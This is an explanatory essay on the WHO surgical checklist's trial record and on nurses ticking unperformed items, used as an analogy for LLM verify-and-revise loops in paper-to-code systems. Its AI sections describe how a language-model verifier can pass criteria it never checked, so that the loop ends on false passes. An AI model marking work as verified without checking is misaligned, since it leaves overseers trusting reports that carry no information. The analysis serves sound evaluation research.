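# Ticking without checking: what the WHO surgical checklist's record says about AI verification loops

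## The two checklists and the difference between a mark and a check

The WHO Surgical Safety Checklist is a single page of 19 items that an operating team goes through aloud at three points in an operation. The World Health Organization (WHO) published it in 2008 as part of a campaign to reduce deaths from surgery, and revised it in January 2009. The items are ordinary, such as whether this is the right patient and whether a nurse has counted the sponges. Many operating teams already took most of these steps, but few took all of them reliably. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) reported fewer deaths and complications after eight hospitals adopted the list, and according to WHO (2009), a majority of the world's surgical providers use it.

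Some paper-to-code systems, which are AI systems that read a research paper and write code to implement its method, have recently begun to use checklists too. They first list requirements from the paper. A language model then marks each requirement pass or fail, the system revises the code where it failed, and the cycle repeats until everything passes. As in surgery, the work ends with a column of marks. People who read the marks usually want to know things like whether the patient had the drug or whether the code does what the paper describes, but every item can be ticked even when the answer is no.

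### Nineteen items, three pauses

The surgical checklist's instructions come in two editions, WHO (2008) and WHO (2009). Seven items come before anaesthesia, with at least a nurse and the anaesthetist present. The patient confirms identity, site, procedure and consent. The team confirms the surgeon's mark on the skin, the anaesthesia equipment and drugs, and a working pulse oximeter (a sensor for pulse and blood oxygen). The anaesthetist says whether the patient has allergies, a difficult airway or a risk of heavy bleeding. Seven more items come just before the incision, with the surgeon also present: introductions by name and role, a joint confirmation of patient, procedure and incision site, antibiotics, imaging, and one item each for the concerns of the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses. The last five come before the patient leaves the room and cover the name of the procedure, the counts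 of instruments, sponges and needles, the specimen labels, any faulty equipment and the plan for recovery.

One person, the coordinator, runs the checklist. This is often the circulating nurse, who moves about the room instead of standing scrubbed at the table. The coordinator asks each question, and the person who should know the answer replies, such as the anaesthetist on antibiotics or the scrub nurse on sterility. The coordinator can also stop the team from moving on until it has dealt with a step, which WHO admits may irritate people.

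The paper form matters little in this design. Hospitals can choose whether to file it, and WHO warns that the list will probably do far less good if a team uses it "solely as a written instrument". The two editions differ on what a tick means. In 2008 WHO made the coordinator responsible for "checking the boxes" and gave rules for when a box had to stay empty, for instance when a team in an emergency skipped the identity step or went ahead without a pulse oximeter. In 2009 WHO made the coordinator responsible for "performing the safety checks" and dropped the rules about empty boxes. A team that skips the identity step must now agree to proceed. The change was probably sensible for a tool meant to make people talk, but it left less written guidance on what a tick should mean.

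The antibiotic item, "Has antibiotic prophylaxis been given within the last 60 minutes?", shows the effect. A dose lowers the risk of wound infection if the drug has reached the tissue by the time the surgeon cuts. The coordinator asks the question aloud and the person who gives the drug, usually the anaesthetist, replies. If there has been no dose, the patient gets one now; if the dose is more than an hour old, the team considers another. In the 2008 edition, the box stays blank if the team decides against a second dose, but the 2009 edition omits this instruction. The form offers "yes" and "not applicable" but has no box for "no", so a missed dose can show up only as a blank.

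### A checklist for code

The code version is a verify-and-revise loop. It starts from criteria, each a single pass-or-fail requirement for the code. *RePro* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2025) extracted about 164 of them per paper. A verifier takes one criterion and the code and returns a pass or a fail with a short explanation. A planner turns the failures into a list of changes, file by file, and an editor makes only those changes. Then the verifier starts over. The loop stops when every criterion passes or after a set number of rounds, which is four in *RePro*.

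Under that stopping rule, a wrong fail gets a second look, because the editor returns to the code and the verifier then checks the result, but a false pass triggers no further check. Suppose the verifier has a one-in-ten chance of passing a criterion the code doesn't meet, and the editor never repairs the fault. Over four independent readings, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.9⁴, about 34 per cent, and if this is the only criterion still failing, one false pass ends the loop. Readings of nearly the same code by the same model will not be independent, but whatever the correlation, the chance stays between 10 and 40 per cent.

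The verifier is usually a language model acting as judge, and it generates its verdict as text. The prompt contains the paper, one criterion and some code, and the response contains an explanation and a 0 or a 1. The number doesn't come from a separate measuring instrument like a pulse oximeter. The explanation may point to the line that shows whether the criterion is met, and a person can look at that line, but the verdict would have the same form if the model had overlooked it.

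Static verification means judging code by reading it, while execution-based verification means running the code and examining what it does. Zhou and colleagues commit to static verification when they write the criteria, since their instructions count a claim as verifiable if a reviewer can confirm it by inspecting the code and configuration files, without rerunning the experiment.

Many of the numbers on independent grading, meaning assessment by a grader outside the loop against criteria that the loop did not write, come from one benchmark, *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). It uses 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference. An author of each paper helped break its replication into a tree of requirements, which the system under test never sees. The leaves, or ends of the branches, number 8,316 in total, and each is graded pass or fail. A parent's score is the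 weighted average of its children's scores, and the score at the root is the grade.

The leaves come in three types. By the paper-by-paper counts, 3,674 are "Code Development" leaves, which assess whether the source code appears to contain a correct implementation of a step. Another 4,076 are "Execution" leaves, which assess whether a step took place when the graders ran the submission on a clean machine. The remaining 566 are "Result Match" leaves, which assess whether the results agree with the paper's findings. Starace and colleagues say they wanted all three because, although correct code would give the right results, in practice nobody can fully establish that code is correct without running it.

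Running it is expensive, so they also released PaperBench Code-Dev, which skips the run and grades only the Code Development leaves. That cuts grading costs by about 85 per cent and removes the need for costly graphics processors. They call it less robust, and for OpenAI's o1 model, scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.48. Both RePro and *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) report results on this cheaper version.

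On three of the papers, the best human attempts, by people with or working towards doctorates in machine learning, scored 72.4 per cent on Code Development, which is graded by reading the code, but only 20.4 on Execution and 8.9 on Result Match. Some of that drop may come from experiments that nobody ran, so it doesn't measure false passes. The benchmark's own judge, also a language model, had most trouble with Code Development. Against human graders' verdicts on partial replications of five papers, its F1 score (a combined measure of wrong passes and missed ones, with 1 as perfect) was 0.72 on Code Development leaves and 0.94 on Result Match leaves. When a submission is too long for the model to take in whole, the judge sees at most the ten files it ranked most relevant.

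### One antibiotic and one learning rate

Four things can be true of any requirement, and none guarantees the next. First, the requirement is on the list. Second, it has a mark, which is a recorded verdict such as a tick, a "yes" or a pass. Third, somebody did the check, which is the act that the item names. Fourth, the condition holds, meaning that the world, or the code, is as it should be.

The antibiotic item serves as the example from surgery. The example from code is a criterion that Zhou and colleagues extracted from a study of GPT-2, a small language model: "The learning rate is set to 1e-6 for DPO training." DPO, direct preference optimization, trains a language model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. The learning rate, here a factor of one millionth, controls the size of each adjustment to the model. The verifier can check the criterion by finding where DPO training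 starts and tracing which value reaches the optimizer, the part of the program that makes the adjustments, or by running the program and printing the value. Once an item is on the list, the other three facts can combine in eight ways.

| Marked? | Checked? | True? | Antibiotic before incision | Learning rate of 1e-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The anaesthetist reports a dose 30 minutes ago; the nurse ticks | The verifier traces 1e-6 to the optimizer and passes it |
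| Yes | Yes | No | The anaesthetist says yes in good faith, but the dose is 75 minutes old | The verifier reads 1e-6 in the settings file; the training script ignores that file and uses 1e-5 |
| Yes | No | Yes | The nurse ticks without asking; the patient has had the dose | The verifier passes the criterion without finding the line, which happens to be right |
| Yes | No | No | The nurse ticks without asking; the drug is still in the syringe | The verifier passes the criterion without finding the line, which has 1e-5 |
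| No | Yes | Yes | The team confirms the dose aloud and nobody touches the form | The verifier finds 0.000001, misses that it equals 1e-6, and returns a fail |
| No | Yes | No | The anaesthetist says no; the box stays empty | The verifier finds 1e-5 and returns a fail |
| No | No | Yes | The team skips the pause; the patient has had the dose | The verifier never sees the right file and returns a fail |
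| No | No | No | The team skips both the pause and the dose | The verifier never sees the file, which has 1e-5, and returns a fail |

A checklist helps when a check finds a problem, as when the anaesthetist says no and gives the dose before the surgeon cuts, or the verifier finds 1e-5 and the editor corrects it. The harm comes when an item is marked although its condition is false. That can happen because nobody checked or because the check was too weak to catch the fault. The form looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Making sure that the verifier reads the settings file, for example, doesn't help if the script ignores that file.

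All of this assumes that the item is on the list. WHO left precautions against blood clots off its checklist to keep it short, and suggested that hospitals might add them. When Zhou and colleagues compared their extracted criteria with the PaperBench trees, the criteria were missing about 21 per cent of the Code Development leaves, mostly because the information was in figures or authors' supplements that their text extraction could not reach. Code can pass every extracted criterion and still get all the missing items wrong.

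People confuse the check with the condition in practice, too. *Using the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist to Direct Perioperative Quality Improvement* (Garland, Kheng and colleagues, 2017) describes data collectors who recorded checklist items at a trauma hospital in Battambang, Cambodia. When asked whether a sponge count had taken place after the operation, the collectors at first thought the question was whether a sponge had been left in the wound, and they answered that question even when there had been no count. They also recorded the sterility of the instruments as confirmed in every case during a period when the hospital had no chemical sterility indicators. The instruments may well have been sterile, but nobody could confirm it in the way the item intends.

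The condition itself can be less precise than its wording. *The application of evidence-based measures to reduce surgical site infections* (Andersson, Bergh and colleagues, 2012) reports that antibiotic infusions observed at a Swedish orthopaedic hospital lasted from about 15 minutes to an hour, so a dose "given" at nine o'clock might have started or finished then. The times in the patient records differed from the observed end of the infusion by roughly 5 to 25 minutes, which is a lot in a 60-minute window. A learning rate can be ambiguous in the same way. Many training programs vary it as they run, so "set to 1e-6" could describe the starting value or the peak.

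Andersson and colleagues also noticed that a check can find a problem without changing what happens next. The pause before incision reminded staff of doses they had missed. But staff rarely told the surgeon when an infusion was incomplete, and surgeons who heard that the timing was wrong generally went ahead anyway.

### When a mark carries information

A mark can be right most of the time and still be worthless, because it is evidence for a condition only if it appears more often when the condition is true than when it is false. A reader who sees the mark should multiply the odds that the condition holds by the ratio P(mark | true) / P(mark | false).

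Garland and colleagues found that 271 of the 402 patients who should have had an antibiotic within the hour before incision received it on time, odds of about 2 to 1. If a nurse ticked that box in every operation, two ticks in three would be correct, but a reader would learn nothing from any of them, because the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the odds would stay at 2 to 1. If the nurse instead ticked it for 95 per cent of the punctual doses and 20 per cent of the other cases, the ratio would be 4.75, and a tick would raise the probability of a punctual dose from 67 per cent to about 91.

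A verify-and-revise loop that runs to completion always ends with a pass on every line, like the first nurse's paperwork. Those passes may still be informative, because a demanding verifier may have made it hard for a fault to pass, but the finished column does not show how demanding the verifier was. In both the operating room and the loop, we need to find out what raises P(mark | false) towards P(mark | true), because when the two are equal, the mark carries no information about the condition.

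## What the surgical checklist trials found

Studies of the surgical checklist have reported everything from a near-halving of deaths to no clear change. Taken together, they point to a real but fairly modest benefit. When a hospital reports completing the checklist in nearly every operation but its patients do no better, staff may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks, or they may have done checks that don't prevent much harm. Researchers have argued since 2014 about which explanation fits the disappointing results. Poor use probably explains some of the variation in results, but the most direct evidence for this, which relates outcomes to how much of the checklist a team completed, is weaker than it looks.

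### Eight hospitals, then a whole province

*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* compared 3,733 patients treated before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 treated afterwards at the same eight hospitals, and had no other comparison group. The hospitals ranged from Toronto General to a rural district hospital in Tanzania with three operating rooms. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent.

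The investigators also tracked six of the checklist's steps, including the sponge count and the antibiotic in the hour before incision. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2 to 56.7 per cent. The share who received antibiotics on time rose from 56 to 83 per cent, partly because three hospitals changed where staff gave the drug.

If the checklist's steps reduced complications, complications should have fallen most where staff improved most at carrying them out. At one hospital in a poorer country, timely antibiotics rose from 30 to 96 per cent, sponge counts rose from none to 92 per cent, and complications fell from 21.4 to 5.5 per cent. Without that hospital, complications across the other seven still fell from about 10 to 7 per cent. At another hospital, in a rich country, complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent even though staff carried out all six steps for almost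 the same share of patients before the checklist (94.1 per cent) as after it (94.2 per cent).

Something other than those six steps must have changed at the rich hospital. It could have been the introductions and briefings, which the investigators could not measure. It could also have been chance, or the Hawthorne effect, which is people's tendency to work better when they know they are being studied. The investigators found that the result held whether or not a data collector was in the room, but this is only partly reassuring, because the surgical team filled in the study's forms itself when no data collector was there.

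Van Klei, Hoff and colleagues (2012) then found a much smaller effect at a Dutch university hospital. In the records of 25,513 adults, deaths within 30 days fell from 3.13 to 2.85 per cent after the hospital introduced the checklist. After adjusting for differences between the patients, they found an odds ratio for death of 0.85. Because deaths were rare, this means about 15 per cent fewer deaths.

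A much larger test in ordinary conditions came from Ontario, where the government made hospitals publish their checklist compliance from July 2010. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) asked every surgical hospital in the province when it had adopted a checklist. Most used a Canadian version of WHO's. For each of 101 hospitals, they compared a three-month period ending three months before adoption with one starting three months after it. The periods covered 109,341 procedures before adoption and 106,370 after.

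Adjusted mortality fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but chance could account for both changes. No hospital had a statistically significant change in deaths. Six had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more. Recorded compliance across the province was 92 per cent in the spring of 2010 and never fell below 98 per cent after that. O'Leary, Wijeysundera and Crawford (2016), in *Effect of surgical safety checklists on pediatric surgical complications in Ontario*, found much the same in children, with complications at 4.08 per cent before the checklist was introduced and 4.12 per cent after.

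The Dutch and Ontario studies found similar relative falls in mortality, 9 per cent in the Dutch hospital's raw death rate and 8 per cent in Ontario's adjusted rate. Van Klei and colleagues concluded that the checklist had reduced mortality in the Dutch hospital, whereas Urbach and colleagues found no significant reduction in Ontario. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, which give the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, run from 0.73 to 0.98 for the Dutch odds ratio and from 0.80 to 1.03 for Ontario's. Only the Dutch interval excludes 1, which would mean no effect, and the difference is narrow. Both intervals are well above 0.5, which would mean roughly a halving of deaths.

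### Trials and comparison groups

A hospital's death rate can change for reasons unrelated to a checklist, so a before-and-after study needs a way to estimate what would have happened without one. De Vries and colleagues therefore collected the same data at five control hospitals when they tested SURPASS (the Surgical Patient Safety System), a longer Dutch checklist that covers care from before the operation until discharge. HMP Global Learning Network reported that complications at the hospitals using the checklist fell from 27.3 to 16.7 per 100 patients, and deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent. Staff completed a median of 80 per cent of the items. The result is impressive, but SURPASS is a more ambitious intervention than WHO's one-page checklist.

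The main randomised evidence on the WHO checklist comes from a stepped-wedge trial in Norway, reported in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015). In this design, every group starts without the checklist, and the groups switch to it permanently, one after another, in random order. Researchers can then compare each group with its own past and with the groups that have not yet switched. The design suits an intervention that most people already believe in, because every group eventually gets it. But operations with the checklist tend to happen later than those without it, so the analysis has to separate the checklist's effect from other changes over time.

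The Norwegian trial introduced the checklist in five surgical specialties at two hospitals. After a three-month baseline, one specialty switched to the checklist every three to four weeks. The complication rate fell from 19.9 per cent over 2,212 operations before the switch to 11.5 per cent over the 2,263 later operations in which staff used all three parts of the checklist. Including another 820 operations in which staff used only part of the checklist or none of it, the rate after the switch was 12.4 per cent, still a large drop. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent, which could be chance. Nearly all of that fall came from the smaller hospital, where the rate went from 1.9 to 0.2 per cent, while at the larger one it went from 1.4 to 1.3.

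*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, criticised the trial for leaving out the 820 operations and for comparing unlike groups. The groups did differ, with orthopaedics making up 33 per cent of operations before the switch and 55 per cent after it, largely because orthopaedics switched first and so used the checklist longest. But the result barely changed when Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty, urgency, type of anaesthetic and the patient's age and health. The odds of a complication were 1.91 times as high without the checklist as with it before the adjustment, and 1.95 times as high after it.

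A bigger worry is that Haugen and colleagues randomized the order of only five specialties. Random assignment evens out hidden differences when there are many units, and five is very few. They also did not calculate how similar operations within the same specialty were. If they were very similar, the study's confidence intervals are too narrow.

Chaudhary and colleagues randomised 700 individual patients at a hospital in India. According to the same review, deaths, bleeding and wound complications were lower with the checklist, but the total complication rate was not. The staff knew which patients were getting the checklist and may well have followed some of its practices with the other patients too, which would hide some of its benefit.

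*Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) reports on a state-wide programme that South Carolina hospitals chose to join, whereas Ontario had mandated the checklist. The hospitals worked through 12 steps, which included winning over staff before the rollout, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*. At the 14 hospitals that finished, 30-day mortality fell from 3.38 per cent in 2010 to 2.84 per cent in 2013. At the state's other 44 hospitals, it rose from 3.50 to 3.71 per cent (Mathias, 2017).

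The two sets of hospitals started close together, and a statewide trend can't explain why they moved apart, but self-selection can. A hospital with the management and energy to finish a 12-step programme might have improved during those three years with another project, or with none.

The longest series comes from a Scottish study by Ramsay and colleagues, which covers more than five million admissions between 2000 and 2014. It is one of 13 studies in the 2024 review *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. Surgical mortality was falling by 0.003 per cent a year before the checklist, by 0.069 per cent a year while hospitals introduced it, and by 0.019 per cent a year afterwards. Non-surgical patients showed no such improvement. This is good evidence that something changed in surgery specifically, but the checklist was part of a national safety programme,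 and the figures don't isolate the checklist's effect.

Death rates are the easiest measure to compare across these studies, because a death is harder to miscode than a complication. The rates below are still not fully comparable, because some studies counted only deaths in hospital.

| Where | Protection against time trends | Deaths before | Deaths after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
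| Eight pilot hospitals | None | 1.5% | 0.8% | −47% |
| Dutch hospitals using SURPASS | Five control hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% | −47% |
| Dutch university hospital | None | 3.13% | 2.85% | −9% |
| Ontario | None | 0.71% | 0.65% | −8% |
| Norway | Specialties still waiting | 1.6% | 1.0% | −38% |
| South Carolina, 14 hospitals | 44 other hospitals, where deaths rose 6% | 3.38% | 2.84% | −16% |

*Safety of surgery* (González Mariño, 2024) examined three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. All three found that the checklist was associated with fewer deaths and complications, but the paper rated confidence in their results as critically low, partly because most of the underlying studies were observational. Pooling studies makes an estimate more precise but doesn't remove a bias they share.

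### Completed and unfinished checklists

If how well teams use the checklist explains the spread, patients should do better when teams complete all of it. They appear to do much better. At the Dutch university hospital, van Klei and colleagues found an odds ratio for death of 0.44 when staff had completed the checklist, 1.09 when they had completed part of it and 1.16 when they had completed none.

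*Surgical Checklist Implementation Project* (Mayer, Sevdalis and colleagues, 2016) found a similar gradient for complications among 6,714 patients at five English hospitals. The complication rate was 16.9 per cent when staff completed no part of the checklist, 15.2 per cent with one part, 13.6 per cent with two and 9.7 per cent with all three. After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of a complication with a complete checklist were 0.57 times the odds with none. The study found no link between checklist completion and deaths, but too few patients died to expect to find one.

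A gradient like this can appear even if the checklist has no effect on deaths. Suppose that of 1,000 operations, 800 are routine with a 1 per cent death rate and 200 are emergencies with a 10 per cent death rate. Suppose also that teams finish the checklist in 90 per cent of the routine operations but only 30 per cent of the emergencies. Then about 1.7 per cent of patients with a finished checklist die, compared with 6.7 per cent of the rest. The death rate is about three-quarters lower with a finished checklist, but only because teams finished it more often in the safer operations.

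Teams really do leave the checklist unfinished more often in dangerous cases. Fox News reported that van Klei's team gave this as one reason for its results: critically ill patients who needed emergency surgery were less likely to have a completed checklist. In *Impact of surgical checklist and its completion on complications and mortality in urgent colorectal procedures*, staff recorded a reason for each of 62 incomplete checklists, and in 17 cases it was that the patient was unstable. (The commonest reason was more mundane. Somebody was missing, usually the surgeon.)

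Statistical adjustment is meant to correct for differences between patients, and in the Dutch data the correction was large. Urbach and colleagues quote an odds ratio of 0.23 from that study for fully completed checklists, apparently before adjustment. Adjusting for the recorded differences raised it to 0.44, and unrecorded differences could easily move it further.

The overall Dutch figure of 0.85 avoids the problem because it compares all patients after the checklist was introduced with all patients before, whether or not staff completed it. Staff completed the checklist in 39 per cent of operations. If those patients have a ratio of 0.44 and the rest have one of about 1.1, the average is also about 0.85. Either of two explanations could produce these figures. Perhaps completed checklists more than halved deaths and unfinished ones did nothing, or perhaps the checklist lowered everyone's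 risk by about 15 per cent and teams tended to finish it for the patients who were safest to begin with.

The Norwegian trial weakly supports the second account. Its published rates imply that the complication rate was about 15 per cent in the 820 operations with a partial checklist or none, well below the 19.9 per cent before the rollout. If only a finished checklist helped, those patients should have done no better than before. Some habits may have carried over into operations where nobody finished the form, though the shift towards orthopaedics could also explain part of the difference.

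In the English data the biggest drop, from 13.6 to 9.7 per cent, is between two completed parts of the checklist and three. When only two were completed, the missing part was nearly always the sign-out at the end. Mayer and colleagues suggest that the sign-out plays a critical role. It can help, for instance by catching a missing sponge or settling the plan for recovery. But it comes after the operation, and a team that has just struggled with a bleeding patient may skip it. In that case the trouble caused the unfinished checklist. The risk score that Mayer and colleagues adjusted for includes blood loss and contamination, which removes some of this problem but probably not all.

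The researchers also could not tell how far completing the checklist reflected a team's existing attitudes to safety. Even assuming that the link between completion and fewer complications was wholly causal, they calculated that full completion for every patient would have prevented 14 per cent of complications. That reduction is worthwhile, but much smaller than the 36 per cent fall at the eight pilot hospitals.

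*Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality* (Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues, 2019) offers better evidence that good use matters, because it follows particular steps through to the harms they are meant to prevent. Across 3,702 procedures from the Norwegian trial, antibiotic timing improved, staff warmed more patients during surgery, and infections fell from 7.4 to 3.6 per cent. Both steps could plausibly prevent infection, which links the check to the outcome. The checklist's effect on staff behaviour is also easier to believe than a drop in every kind of complication at once.

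### The dispute over Ontario

Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health wrote the editorial that accompanied the Ontario study. His explanation for the result was that the checklist "was not actually used" (quoted in The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*). He thought that gaming was universal and that nobody could know the true compliance. He pointed to the Dutch figure of 39 per cent and to a British study in which observers saw far less compliance than Ontario's hospitals reported. Healthy Debate's *Safe surgery checklists* reports that Alberta hospitals put their compliance near 100 per cent until an observational audit found the checklist properly completed in 41 per cent of procedures.

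When the South Carolina results came out, Atul Gawande, who helped run the eight-hospital study, told Medical Xpress (2017) that checklists can reduce deaths, but not if teams "treat them as just ticking a box".

Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, replied that their critics had hardly considered that the checklist might not do much. Some critics had attacked the study's methods, but the studies that found large benefits had used the same methods. Sceptics had distrusted those studies too, because before-and-after comparisons tend to exaggerate a treatment's effect. A halving of deaths was more than the checklist's parts could achieve even together. Some of those parts, such as monitoring the patient's oxygen, had been standard in North America for decades, so a checklist could hardly add much.

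Both sides cite the same study of surgical harm in Colorado and Utah, whose lead author was Gawande. The eight-hospital paper cites it among the evidence that at least half of surgical complications are avoidable, while Urbach and colleagues cite it for the claim that far fewer than half of deaths are avoidable. Both claims can be true, but the second makes a 47 per cent drop in deaths hard to believe.

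Urbach and his colleagues warn that a study will exaggerate the checklist's benefit if it counts only patients with complete checklists, because the sickest patients are left out of the "after" group. This objection applies to Norway's headline figure and to the comparisons of full with partial completion, but not to the eight-hospital study, which enrolled patients consecutively. That study's weaknesses are that it had no control group and that staff knew they were being studied.

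Ontario's death rates can be used to estimate how low compliance must have been for Leape to be right. The change in those rates depends on how often teams used the checklist, multiplied by how much it helped when they did. If the checklist prevents 47 per cent of deaths when a team uses it and none otherwise, and teams use it equally often for all kinds of patients, Ontario's odds ratio of 0.91 would imply that teams truly used it in about one operation in five. The lower end of the confidence interval, 0.80, would allow about 43 per cent. The Dutch figure of 39 per cent and the Albertan figure of 41 per cent are both just below that limit.

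Leape's reading is possible, but the odds ratio would be the same if teams used the checklist every time and it prevented 9 per cent of deaths. It's impossible to tell from Ontario's data which explanation is right.

Leape also said that three months was too short to see an effect. This objection is weak, because the eight pilot hospitals began collecting data in the first week of checklist use and most finished within three months, whereas Ontario's measurements began three months after adoption. Urbach and colleagues tried longer and shorter periods and got similar results. It may take years to build a culture in which people speak up, but the early studies were not measuring that culture either.

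The Ontario study, which covered more than 200,000 procedures, was big enough to detect the large effects that earlier studies had found, as Urbach and colleagues say, but its critics are right that it could easily have missed a smaller one. By a simple calculation that ignores differences between hospitals, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in deaths of about 14 per cent. If the true effect was the fall it observed, from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, its chance of reaching statistical significance was only about 40 per cent, and a reliable test would have needed nearly 300,000 procedures in each period. A fall of that size would prevent about one death in every 1,700 operations. The results therefore rule out a halving of deaths across the province, but they are compatible with a benefit that most patients would want.

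Gawande objected that Ontario's sample had too few risky operations. About 61 per cent were day cases, compared with about 10 per cent at the eight pilot hospitals, so the average patient had less to gain. But Urbach and colleagues also reported that mortality fell from 1.71 to 1.58 per cent among inpatients and from 4.51 to 4.12 per cent among emergency patients. Both groups were at higher risk than the average patient in the original study, yet their death rates fell by only 8 or 9 per cent, and both declines could be due to chance. So Ontario's many low-risk patients do not explain why the study found no halving of deaths.

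The standard of care before the checklist is a more promising explanation. Urbach told Healthy Debate that he had not expected large gains because Ontario's operating rooms were already so good. The pilot data offer some support for this. The death rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent at the four hospitals in rich countries, which could be chance, and from 2.1 to 1.0 per cent at the four in poorer countries. If a team already gives the antibiotic on time, asking about it will rarely change anything, however sincerely someone asks.

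Time trends are unlikely to have hidden a benefit from the checklist in Ontario, because surgical outcomes usually improve from year to year, which would make the checklist look better than it was. The complication figures are less reliable than the death figures because they come from administrative records, as Gawande argued and Urbach and colleagues partly concede. Recorded deep-vein thrombosis more than doubled after the checklist was introduced, from 0.03 to 0.07 per cent. A change in how hospitals recorded clots seems a more likely cause than the checklist itself.

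The original claim that a one-page checklist halves deaths is probably wrong for hospitals like Ontario's. The better-controlled studies still find benefits, and South Carolina's result makes it plausible that teams who want the checklist benefit more from it than teams who have to report on it. How much more is unclear because the South Carolina hospitals differed from Ontario's in far more than enthusiasm. Settling the disagreement between Leape and Urbach would have required observers in Ontario's operating rooms, because hospitals could have reported 99 per cent compliance whichever of them was right.

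## How surgical items are ticked without being done

Ontario's hospitals were still reporting near-perfect compliance in the late 2010s, when Facey, Baxter and colleagues spent a year in one of them watching both the operations and the paperwork. *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* (2024) describes the site, a large teaching hospital it calls C&C. The researchers observed 51 operations over 185 hours, questioned twelve nurses on the spot, interviewed eight people who had helped design or introduce the checklist, and surveyed operating-room staff twice. Nancy Baxter had also worked on the Ontario study that found no clear fall in deaths.

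Nurses at C&C often ticked every box before the surgeon made the first cut. This did not surprise the clinicians on the research team.

### How one hospital produced its figure

The team at C&C runs the checklist aloud, but the hospital's compliance figure comes from a separate form that the circulating nurse fills in on the patient's electronic record. The provincial health ministry considers checklist compliance in funding decisions. It asked the hospital only for the percentage of operations in which the team had performed the checklist, and nobody audited that number.

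The nurse who fills in the form vouches for other people's work. Surgeons generally lead the checklist, and the nurse is supposed to watch each step and then record it. Facey and colleagues never saw a surgeon stop to make sure the nurse could keep track. Nurses also can't make a surgeon go through the list, and staff told the researchers that some surgeons were rude or hostile and faced no consequences. One nurse asked, "why is it up to us to bring it up?"

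The problem is worst with the debrief, the hospital's name for the sign-out at the end of an operation. By then the surgeon has often left and everyone else is getting the room ready for the next patient. The nurses agreed that "we never do debriefs". To record one, a nurse has to go back through the chart to a form where a colleague may have entered the earlier pauses hours before. The software allows a "no", but it highlights the "yes" fields in red, and most nurses did not regard "no" as a real option. One wrote in the survey that the chart could not be completed without a "yes", even if some of the team had not taken part.

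If the nurse leaves the box blank, the system flags an error, sometimes three weeks later. It treats the blank as incomplete charting, so it alerts the nurse who finished the chart. That nurse may not have been in the room when the step was due. A nurse whom the researchers call Emily said that by then you won't remember what happened, so "you'll always say 'yes'". She wouldn't go back to the surgeon, who would only reply, "of course we did".

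The correction process also produces false ticks. A nurse who left the debrief blank because it hadn't happened would do more work and end up with the same record as everyone else.

Pre-charting avoids that work by marking an item complete before the event it records has happened. A nurse called Amelia showed a researcher a screen on which she had ticked every box while the team was still putting the patient to sleep. She said that the hospital had a 100 per cent goal for completed charts, that she disliked being disciplined for gaps, and that the team "always" ran the checklist. She may have been right about the pauses before the incision, in which case those ticks were accurate even though nobody had checked. She was probably wrong about the debrief, since the researchers rarely saw one. The debrief boxes that nurses showed them were still always ticked.

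Staff have an incentive to tick boxes falsely, because managers ask about empty boxes and a false tick usually has no consequences. Another nurse said that the hospital had tried and failed to discipline people for pre-charting, because its software didn't meet the nursing regulator's standards for documentation. Facey and colleagues call the arrangement a moral hazard, a term from insurance for taking risks when someone else will bear the consequences. Surgeons can skip the debrief without getting into trouble, but the nurse who records it as done risks a charge of professional misconduct.

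The study explains how false ticks arise at one hospital, mainly from the nurses' perspective. It was not designed to measure how often they arise. Its fieldwork also began seven years after Ontario made compliance reporting compulsory, so it can't settle whether Lucian Leape was right that hospitals in the outcome study weren't really using the checklist. But it does make his suspicion easier to believe, because the false ticks at C&C came from individual nurses avoiding error reports, and nobody had to invent a statistic.

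Targets and funding don't fully explain the false ticks. Aveling, McCulloch and Dixon-Woods (2013), in *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals*, spent 112 hours observing operations at two British hospitals and one in sub-Saharan Africa, which they call Mbile. Nobody at Mbile monitored the checklist, and a nurse there said that nothing happened to people who didn't fill it in. Nurses still always recorded that someone had marked the operation site, although the hospital had no surgical markers. They also always ticked the introductions, which never took place. During one operation, the observer found that the nurse had recorded the specimen as correctly labelled while it was still inside the patient.

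At Mbile, as at C&C, a nurse filled in a form about more powerful people. The Mbile nurse usually did this alone, without reading the questions aloud. Aveling and colleagues also think that staff felt legally and professionally exposed, in a hospital where they could expect little protection if something went wrong. Staff may have thought a complete form was safer than an honest one, even without a manager asking for it.

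### Recorded and observed compliance

Researchers find out how common empty ticks are by comparing recorded compliance with observed compliance. Recorded compliance is the share of items or operations marked as done in the paperwork, and observed compliance is the share that an independent observer saw being done. The comparison is most useful when both figures come from the same operations.

In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) compared the medical records of 45 gynaecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital with video and sound recorded in the operating room by a system called the OR Black Box. According to the records, staff completed 89 per cent of the items on the hospital's 28-item checklist, but the recordings show that they covered 47 per cent. Every team held some kind of sign-in before anaesthesia and time-out before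 the incision, but nine held no sign-out. The records show a sign-out in 42 of the 45 operations, so at least six of those sign-outs never happened.

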